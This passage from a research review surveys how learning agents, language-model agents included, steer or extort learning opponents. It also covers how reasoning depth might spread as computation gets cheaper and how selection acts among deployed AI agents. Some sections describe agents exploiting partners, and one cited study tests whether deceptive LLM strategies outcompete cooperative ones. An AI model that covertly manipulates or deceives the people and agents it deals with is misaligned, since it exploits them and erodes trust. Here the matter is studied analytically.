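Without the fixed strategies in the pool, the agents defected. They also defected if they were told at the start of each game which strategy or kind of agent they faced, since they then had no reason to learn during the game and could not be steered. With one of the two training methods, pairs of extortioners cooperated at first but in some runs later went back to defection.

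### Language models as shapers

The agents described so far are small networks or short lists of probabilities. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes the same kind of experiment with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Each copy chooses an action by answering with a single letter. They play five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The naive copy updates after each game, while the shaper updates only after all five and sees a running count of every outcome so far.

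The table shows the average payoffs per round after training. The last column gives the payoff that two shapers would have to earn from each other for shapers to replace naive learners completely.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner | Two shapers must earn more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
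| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A rare shaper earns more than the naive learners in all four games, so it could invade. What happens next depends on how two shapers do against each other, which the researchers did not test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shapers would take over even if they defected against each other and earned 1 each, but the population would be no better off than before. In Chicken, two shapers that always went straight would lose 5 each, so shapers would stop spreading at about 14% of the population. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so two shapers average 0 and shapers take over. In the Stag Hunt, naive learners earn almost the maximum of 4 when they meet shapers, so selection would hardly act against the last naive learners.

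The Prisoner's Dilemma figures are suspiciously good for the shaper. Its partner kept cooperating and earned 0.10, when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. An extortioner of the kind Press and Dyson described has to leave its partner something to gain from cooperating. This shaper instead succeeded because its partner had not learned the best response, and it might do much worse against a partner that learned faster.

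The researchers checked some other explanations. Giving a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current game did not turn it into a shaper, although in Chicken the result depended heavily on how each copy tended to play at the start. Shaping still worked when they reworded the instructions, but less well in one case. With the payoffs laid out as a table, the Prisoner's Dilemma shaper earned 3.50 and its partner earned 0.53.

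The experiments used only one small model, in games with two players and two actions, and the agents could not talk to each other. Larger models might be better at shaping or harder to shape.

### Letting an algorithm find the rule

Researchers designed some of the rules in these experiments, and others are behaviours that emerged from training in one particular game. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as the learning rule. After each match, the network takes the agent's experience as input and computes an update to the agent's policy. It has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

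The training mixture was 40% copies of the rule, 40% naive learners and 20% opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. When the rule met a copy of itself, each received credit for the pair's average payoff. This suits an evolutionary question because a common rule mostly meets itself, so its spread depends on that average.

Lee and colleagues then trained a new opponent to do well against the rule, added it to the mixture and continued training. They repeated this six times. This procedure resembles the search for a successful invader in empirical game-theoretic analysis, but here the rule adapts to each invader instead of competing with it for a share of the population.

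In a tournament against established shaping methods, the rule had the best average score both over all the games and against itself. A resident rule needs to score well against itself. The overall score is weaker evidence about selection, because a tournament weights every entrant equally, while in a population the common rules matter most.

*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) applies selection inside each agent. Each agent keeps written skills, and an editor proposes changes to them. The agent adopts a change if the changed version earns enough more than the current one against stored earlier versions of the agent's opponents. This selects among one agent's skills but does not change how many agents use a given learning rule.

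### What a direct test would need

McAvoy and colleagues let the shares of two learning rules in a population change, but neither rule involves predicting how the other player learns. A comparable test with shapers would need more payoffs than these experiments provide.

The most obvious gap is how well shapers do against each other. In the language-model experiment, this result alone determines whether shapers end up as 14% or 100% of the population in Chicken.

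The payoffs would also have to cover the whole time that two agents interact, because payoffs measured after training leave out a shaper's early losses. As with fairness-minded learning, these losses may determine whether shaping spreads when partners soon move on.

A single payoff table may not be enough, however. A learning-aware agent trained in a pool with 75% naive learners may behave differently from one trained with 25%, so its payoffs may change as selection changes the mix. Four rules make ten pairings, and measuring each at five mixes would take fifty sets of training runs. Measurements at very low naive shares would be the most informative, since Meulemans and colleagues found cooperation with 75% naive learners and defection with none.

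A test of higher orders also needs a second-order learner, which none of these pools contains. In the exact version of the experiment by Meulemans and colleagues, a learning-aware agent steers naive learners but treats other learning-aware agents as fixed, just as a naive learner would. A second-order learner would also try to steer the slow updates of the learning-aware agents. It could invade only if it earned more from them than the 1 per round they earn from each other.

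## What limits depth when computation is cheap

Each further order of awareness takes more computation, so a second-order learner would also need a high enough payoff to cover the difference. Many models of selection for depth leave out the cost of this computation, and others treat it as fixed. For AI systems, that cost may be falling quickly. Whether deeper reasoners then spread depends on how much the next level adds to their payoff.

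### Costs and returns

Selection stops favouring deeper reasoning when the next level takes away more fitness than it adds, or when it adds none. To separate these two cases, let a level's gain be how much more a rare newcomer at that level earns than residents one level below, before subtracting the fitness lost to the extra reasoning. For example, the gains from levels 1 to 4 might be 0.30, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005, with each level taking away the same amount of fitness.

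| Cost per level | Level 2 gain after cost | Level 3 gain after cost | Level 4 gain after cost | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.045 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 4 |

Each level adds about a quarter as much as the one before, so cutting the penalty for computation to a quarter makes room for about one more level. If the pattern continued, all the levels above the fourth would together add less than 0.002, compared with 0.405 for the first four.

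If the second gain is instead −0.08, level-2 newcomers earn less than level-1 residents even when computation takes nothing from their payoffs, so making computation easier cannot move the population above level 1. The population could move higher only if a newcomer skipped to a higher level that did well against level 1.

The gain from reasoning one level deeper need not shrink with depth. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player one level above the residents gains 1 by undercutting them. The population therefore climbs all the way to the equilibrium if the payoff penalty for each extra level is less than 1, and stays at level 1 if the penalty is more. In Hawk-Dove, level 3 gains nothing over level 1, so any penalty eliminates it.

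### Which results depend on a cost

| Setting | If depth is free | Does the limit need a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Traveler's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, level-k | Levels keep rising | Yes |
| Deception in Heller and Mohlin's model | Deceivers invade efficient play, unless it is an equilibrium | Yes |
| Third order in de Weerd's competitive games | Its small advantage lets it spread | Yes |
| Centipede game with reasoning errors | Levels 4 and 5 die out | No |
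| Mostly cooperative meetings in Devaine's simulations | Orders 1 and 2 make up most of the population | No |
| Second-order learners among LOLA learners | They cannot invade | No |

Cheaper computation weakens only those limits on depth that depend on its cost. When deeper reasoning gains nothing, as in Stahl's Prisoner's Dilemma, selection still works against it when the cost is small, only more slowly. Economists have studied this case by using complexity as a tie-breaker. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein modelled players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as simple machines, and assumed that when two machines earn the same, players prefer the one with fewer internal states. Binmore and Samuelson showed in 1992 that this tie-breaker gives the game some evolutionarily stable strategies, which it otherwise lacks.

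DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, show that a small complexity cost can change which preferences are stable. In their main example, two players each pick a number. With convenient constants, a player who picks x when the other picks y earns x(3 + y/2 − x). In equilibrium both pick 2 and earn 4. If both players also care about the other's payoff, with one-third the weight of their own, they pick 2.25 and earn 4.22. This preference is stable against all others because players can see each other's preferences and respond to them.

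A player who always picks 2.25 out of habit also earns 4.22, since the caring player's best response to 2.25 is 2.25. If optimizing reduces a player's payoff at all, the habitual player does better. But once everyone picks 2.25 out of habit, a player who always picks 2.06 earns 4.25, and the population moves down to 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that when optimizing reduces a player's payoff, always playing the equilibrium action is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

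The result changes when players face many games, because a habit needs a stored action for each game, while a single preference covers them all. Suppose optimizing lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 and each stored action lowers it by 0.01. With more than ten games, optimizing lowers the payoff less than storing actions does. If the loss from computation shrinks and the loss from storage does not, this threshold falls.

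The secret handshake also depends on how much complexity reduces payoffs. Newcomers who hunt hares with the residents but stags with each other need a more complex strategy than residents who always hunt hares. They earn 1 more than the residents only when they meet each other, so if the extra complexity reduces their payoff by 0.01, they can spread only if they make up more than 1% of the population. If the reduction is 0.001, they need only more than 0.1%. A smaller reduction can thus help a population escape a poor outcome.

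### Is machine reasoning getting cheaper?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on three AI benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, this cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for software engineering is much less certain than those for science and mathematics questions, and it is consistent with no fall. On the science questions, the cost of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

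Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the total cost rises tenfold.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower fall. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate the average price per token (the small unit of text by which providers charge) at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range from 10% to 59%, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

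In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu's result does not refute this, because the per-task series is consistent with either a flat price or a steep fall. The series rests on token counts measured once, in mid-2026, and projected back to earlier months, and it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. The estimates differ partly because Epoch follows the cheapest model that can do a job, while Zhu's main index averages over the market. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only about 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year.

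In the illustration above, each fourfold fall in cost makes one more level affordable. A fall of that size takes six to seven months at Epoch's rate and about 2.7 years at Zhu's. Neither rate applies if staying a level ahead of an opponent means using a better model than the opponent's. The relevant cost is then the cost of the best models, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be rising.

Prices also vary widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions about data, found that a task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM at October 2026 list prices. Whether either is expensive depends on the stakes. An extra level of reasoning that improves a deal by 0.5% is worth half a cent on a $1 deal and $50 on a $10,000 deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can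 complete with a 50% success rate, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and that this share has not risen. For valuable decisions, the price of another level of reasoning may already matter little.

### How deeply language models reason

The usual test of reasoning depth is the number-guessing contest, in which players try to guess a fraction *p* of the average guess. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) assigns level *k* to a guess of 50*p*^*k*. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which frontier models guessed about 18 and people about 37. If the target is two-thirds of the average, the models reasoned at about level 2.5 and people at about level 0.7.

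Such scores may reflect memory, since the models' training data probably includes decades of writing about this contest. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite evidence that models do far worse on randomly generated payoff tables than on named games, and that they keep playing the familiar strategy when the payoffs change.

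Zhang and Sarkar therefore altered three known games and invented a fourth, so that almost every level up to 10 calls for a different action. In one of the altered games, each player asks for a number from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player or 8 for asking for 1 less. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and level 10 for 50. In the new game, five players sit in a ring and the right answers run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model cannot find them by subtracting the same number each time.

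The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro under two conditions. In one, they described the opponent's level to the model. In the other, they showed it 30 of the opponent's past moves, which were somewhat random. The table shows how often the models chose the right action. For the second condition, it includes only the results with the least random moves.

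| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three | Inferring it from 30 moves: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request game | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | under 3% |
| Ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet's low scores come mostly from stopping one step too early when the task called for more than four steps. The individual best responses it did work out were correct. So when the models know whom they face, they can carry out far more steps than people usually do. Zhang and Sarkar did not test beyond level 10.

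The models did much worse when they had to infer their opponent's level of reasoning, except in the request game. In the auction they were usually only one level off, but in the demand game they were rarely close. Against an opponent that did not reason at all, they often identified its action correctly, but then made their answers worse by computing several steps too far.

The models were right more often when their written reasoning addressed what the opponent expected of them. Qwen, for example, scored 30% in those trials and 12% in the rest. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not assign which trials used that kind of reasoning.

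Teo's experiments suggest that some models do not adjust their depth during play. The experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four, so contributing nothing was best for the individual. People start by contributing about half and then gradually contribute less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models did not contribute less in the last round even when told it was the last. Teo also cites a benchmark in which 25 other models did defect in the final round, so this failure may not be general.

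### When depths do not match

An agent that misjudges how deeply its opponent reasons can do badly even if every step of its own reasoning is correct. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents started with the same choice and chose A or B for 15 rounds. Both earned 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same. The agents ran on LLaMA-3.3-70B, with prompts that set their order of theory of mind.

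Two order-0 agents each respond to the other's last choice, so both switch and clash again. Two order-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so neither switches. When agents could see only the previous round, every pair one order apart scored the full 75 points and every other pair scored 0. In a cooking game, pairs one order apart finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, while the others took 84 to 100 (the limit was 100 steps).

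If selection acted on the scores from the first game, half the population would end up at order 1 and the other half would be split between orders 0 and 2 in any proportion. Orders 0 and 2 score the same against every opponent, so selection would eliminate order 2 if it carried even a slight fitness penalty.

The harm depends on the setting. When agents had three actions and chose more randomly, pairs one order apart scored between 47 and 74, and the other pairs scored between 41 and 66. Agents in this setting have more ways to coordinate by accident.

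A player can misjudge a partner's knowledge or associations as well as the partner's depth of reasoning. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses coordination games to test whether models overstate what the other player knows or assume that the other player shares their associations. Further reasoning from such a mistake would carry it forward.

### What cheap computation cannot supply

Learning how an opponent plays requires observations. If a player's choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what both players did in the last three rounds, there are 64 possible histories, and an observer needs at least 64 rounds to see the player's response to each. If the player randomizes, estimating each response to within about 10 percentage points takes about 25 observations per history, or 1,600 rounds in all. An agent with a copy of its opponent could simulate those rounds, but otherwise it has to play them.

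Computation sometimes limits depth even when it is cheap. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), learning an opponent's strategy as a simple machine with a limited number of states is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the work from growing explosively in the worst case. If each extra state doubled the work, a tenfold fall in the price of computation would let the same budget cover only about three more states.

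Observations also go out of date. Albrecht and Stone list modelling opponents whose behaviour changes as an open problem, and note that early methods avoided it by assuming fixed behaviour. Suppose an agent needs 30 rounds to identify its opponent's level and then gains 0.08 a round. If the opponent changes level every 40 rounds, the average gain is 0.02 a round, and if it changes every 30 rounds, there is no gain. Cheaper computation could make this worse by letting opponents change more often.

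Two agents that model each other face this problem from the start. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order from which order's predictions have been most accurate. It scored between 70 and 75 with every fixed-order partner but 0 when paired with a copy of itself, probably because both copies kept making the same adjustment at the same time. Another version, which chose between the orders at random but favoured those with the better record, scored 68 when paired with its own copy.

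Higher-order LOLA learners also need many more rounds of play, because noise makes higher derivatives hard to estimate. Suppose a learner tries policies 0.1 apart and compares their average payoffs. Estimating a second derivative as precisely as a first takes about 1,200 times as many rounds per policy, and a third derivative takes about 50,000 times as many.

Even with exact derivatives, higher-order learners can predict each other's steps less accurately than lower-order ones when learning rates are high, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies with a learning rate of 10, Willi and colleagues found that the mismatch between expected and actual steps grew from 0.06 for LOLA to 6.56 for the fourth order. Their neural network kept the mismatch at 0.002 and needs no derivatives above the second, but it requires access to both players' payoffs and policies.

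### A race or an early stop

Purely competitive games provide the strongest case for a race to greater depth. In the rock-paper-scissors example based on Heller and Mohlin's model, a higher-level player always beats a lower-level one, and five levels coexist when the computation for each extra level lowers a player's payoff by 0.4. If that penalty falls to 0.04, 50 levels can coexist, with 2% of players at each. The average payoff falls from −0.8 to −0.98 because the increase in depth more than offsets the smaller penalty per level. As long as a higher level reliably wins, reducing the penalty increases depth and lowers the average payoff.

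That assumption is doubtful when players have to work out whom they face. In Devaine's hide-and-seek simulations, deeper players beat shallower ones, but their advantage shrank as the difference in depth grew. Zhang and Sarkar similarly found that models able to carry out ten steps on request often misjudged how many to take. The argument for a race therefore applies best to competitive settings where opponents' reasoning is easy to observe or predict, for example because the agents are copies of the same model.

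Elsewhere, selection is more likely to favour agents that can adjust their depth. On Mu and colleagues' scores, the random adaptive agent would easily invade a population of fixed orders, scoring at least 70 against each of them while they average 37.5. It would not quite take over, because its copies score 68 against each other while an order-0 agent scores 73 against it. Order-0 agents could therefore survive at about 6% of the population.

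## What selects among AI agents

In the models so far, a type spreads because it earns more than the others. Because AI agents do not reproduce, they become common when people train, release, choose or copy them, and each of these decisions selects for slightly different traits.

### How an agent becomes common

Training against other agents rewards an agent's total score between updates. Steering its partners' learning raises that score only if they learn during that time. The shaper in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* could learn to steer because it was trained on its total score over several games, during which its naive partner changed.

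A developer deciding which model to release considers test scores, running costs, safety checks and what customers will pay for. Steering directly improves a model's chances of release only if one of the tests includes a partner that learns. Otherwise it spreads as a by-product of other abilities, if at all.

Users want the agent that does best for them, so an agent that steers others in its user's favour should attract more users. But the benefit takes time, and a user who compares agents after a week may see only the early losses.

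Selection comes closest to the replicator equation when firms copy whatever earns most. Steering then spreads as long as steerers earn more than the average. But a firm that can see only its direct rival's results may instead copy the rival whenever the rival does better. Since an extortioner never earns less than its rival, this copying would spread extortion even among Pavlov players, who earn more overall.

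### Users who mislead their own agents

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who have to tell a no-regret learning agent what they want. A learner's regret is the gap between what it has earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the other players. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

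In one example, two firms each let an agent decide how much to produce. A unit costs 1/2 to make and sells for 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, the agents learn to produce 1/6 each, and each firm earns 1/36. If firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The price falls, and firm 2's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. Firm 1 now earns 1/32 at its real cost, and firm 2 earns 1/64.

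Firm 2 has the same incentive. In equilibrium, both firms claim a cost of 2/5. Each then produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, less than if both had reported their true costs.

Misreporting does not always hurt both users. In another of their games, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. She earns 2 if both are honest and about 3 if both choose their best misreports, and the other player gains too. In games like matching pennies, a player can gain by being the only one to misreport, but if both misreport as well as they can, they earn the same as if both were honest.

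The agents in these games have no theory of mind. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that the user needs one, because she has to foresee how the other agent will learn. If she can, she gets the benefit of steering even with a naive agent and doesn't need a deeper one. Otherwise, she would do better with an agent that steers by itself.

### Sellers of unequal speed

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study firms whose software differs in how often it can change prices. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the category's five largest online retailers. Two retailers could change prices every hour, one every day, and two only early on Sunday mornings. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more price changes to the same product over the next three days. For identical products, the daily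 retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

Their explanation is that a slow firm has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will undercut it at once. In their two-firm example, both charge 1 if they are equally fast. If one can respond halfway through the period, the slow firm charges 1.20 and the fast one 1.10. These are the profits to the row firm:

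| | Slow rival | Fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1.08 |
| Fast | 1.21 | 1 |

As in Hawk-Dove, each type does better when it is rare. If firms met at random and copied the more profitable speed, about 72% would end up fast. A third type, twice as fast as the fast type, would earn at least 1.21 against either, so speeds could keep rising until firms respond instantly.

The fast firm only best-responds to the price it sees, while the slow firm has to foresee that response. The fast firm reasons less deeply but earns more, so the firms are not in a race to greater depth. The slow firm still gains from its commitment, earning 1.08 instead of 1.

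In a version of the model that Brown and MacKay fitted to the five retailers, unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. They found that shipping and distribution costs do not explain most of the price differences, but they acknowledge that demand may differ between retailers.

### A rule that limits what a steerer can gain

Firm 1's profit of 1/32 equals its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a quantity if firm 2 then made its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions a steerer can get almost its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. The steerer plays the committed strategy every round and waits for the learner to find the best response.

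Whether the steerer can get more depends on how the learner uses past payoffs. Many common algorithms nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues call these algorithms mean-based and construct a game in which the steerer can exploit them. Each cell below gives the steerer's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
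|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Steerer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steerer's Stackelberg value is 0, because any mixture that leads the learner to choose Right includes Top at least half the time. The steerer can do better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner plays Left, whose total payoff reaches 5 while Mid's falls to −500. Five rounds into the second half, Left's total is back to 0, and the learner switches to Right. Mid would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total doesn't catch up until the very end. The steerer therefore collects 2 in nearly every round of the second half, or about 1 a round overall.

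A no-swap-regret learner avoids this trap. For each action, it checks whether another would have done better in only the rounds where it played that action. Soon after it switches to Right, it finds that Mid would have done better in those rounds, so it changes to Mid and the steerer loses 2 a round.

Deng and colleagues prove that a player trying to steer a learner with low swap regret cannot average more than the player's own Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit holds for every no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary to guarantee this limit in every game, because for any learner without it, there is a game in which the steering player can gain significantly more.

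According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the best long-run reply to a no-swap-regret learner is to play the Stackelberg strategy in every round. A player doing this must know the learner's payoffs but needs no model of how it learns, so deeper learning awareness gains the player nothing, even with unlimited computation.

### What the limit leaves open

No-swap-regret learners can still be invaded. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that if one player keeps using a no-swap-regret rule, the other can guarantee her own Stackelberg value by abandoning it. The rule is therefore stable only when both players already earn about their Stackelberg values.

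In the production example, a firm that always produces 1/4 can spread among learners because it earns 1/32 against a learner, while learners earn 1/36 against each other. But two firms that both produce 1/4 push the price down to their cost and earn nothing, so firms of this type would stop spreading at about 18% of the population.

The limit can also take many rounds to apply. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a game in which the steerer can earn 0.5 a round more than its Stackelberg value while the learner's swap regret is still 0.005 a round. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the best guarantee he cites brings swap regret below 0.05 only after about 5,300 rounds. In games with private information or several moves, the learner has to meet stronger conditions for the limit to hold.

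Steering several learners at once is harder than steering one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the player steering them gets less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners' choices can become correlated.

No-regret learners also forgo the gains from cooperation themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting. Other players can't extort it or lead it to cooperate. With the payoffs used for Stahl's players, learners earn 1 a round from each other. Tit-for-tat players would lose a little to learners at first and then also earn 1 a round, but they would earn 3 a round from each other. If matches are long, even a small group of tit-for-tat players could invade a population of learners.

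### Tournaments among language models

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) put language models into evolving populations with the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Most of its seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The models were given the payoffs, the moves so far in the match and the chance of the match ending after each round (10%, 25% or 75%).

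After everyone had played everyone else, each type's numbers changed according to

new number = old number × (type's average score per move / mean score of all types)²

The researchers rounded the results, adjusted the total back to 24, and repeated the process for five phases. A type with two copies that scores 20% above the mean gets 2.88 copies, which rounds to three. By this formula, a type with two copies disappears only if it scores less than half the mean.

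The language models almost always survived and sometimes spread. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt them badly in hostile populations. In a final tournament with three language models and a program that guesses which simple strategy it faces, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated even more than OpenAI's model but did better when the two played each other.

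Since the models received identical instructions, these differences probably come from how each company trained its model. Probably none of the companies selected for them. Each tournament ran only once, though, and with 24 agents a little luck can change which ones survive. The five models were also small or old by the standards of 2026. No model remembered earlier matches, so the tournaments tested strategies but not how well agents can steer opponents that learn.

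Other researchers have changed what selection acts on. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models are told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and write a strategy, which becomes a computer program. The programs play matches of 1,000 rounds, and selection favours the higher scorers. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the replicator equation to three types of agent built on the Kimi-K2 model, starting from equal shares, to see whether deceptive strategies outcompete cooperative ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses evolution only as a comparison, calculating how a population of 100 would imitate four fixed rules and comparing the result with how language models play.

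### How this differs from selection in nature

Biological evolution is usually slow compared with learning, so a steerer has time to benefit. A long horizon similarly helped the fairness-minded learners that McAvoy and colleagues studied. An AI agent might complete thousands of deals before its developer replaces it, which favours steering. But a user can switch agents within days, which favours agents that take their gains immediately.

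Developers also copy whole agents exactly and can change many things at once. They could add two abilities that are useless without each other, whereas Gavrilets and Vose's simulated brains took thousands of generations to acquire such a pair. They could also skip a level of reasoning that does worse than the one below it. Changing many things at once therefore favours deeper reasoning wherever the only obstacle is an intermediate step that brings no advantage.

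Copying produces populations in which many agents are the same model, so an agent often meets copies of itself. This hurts steerers that do badly against their own kind. In the production example, a leader can invade the learners only if fewer than one in nine of its meetings are with its own copies.

This protection disappears if leaders can identify each other, by name or by style, and produce only 1/8 each when they meet. They then earn 1/32 against any opponent, while learners earn at most 1/36, so leaders take over from any starting share. Buyers would pay 3/4 instead of 2/3. Recognition can also favor less depth, because a simple agent can benefit when others see that it is simple. Either advantage lasts only until other agents learn to imitate the signal.

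People can also intervene in ways that have no counterpart in nature. Hartline describes how a regulator could use market data to check whether a firm's pricing algorithm has low swap regret. Requiring low swap regret would favour agents that learn over agents that steer. A leader that produces 1/4 while its rival produces 1/8 would fail the test if the regulator knew its costs, because its best response is 3/16. But 1/4 would be the best response for a firm with a cost of 3/8, the false figure that firm 1 gave its agent. If the regulator had to estimate costs from the same data, the leader would look like an honest firm with lower costs.
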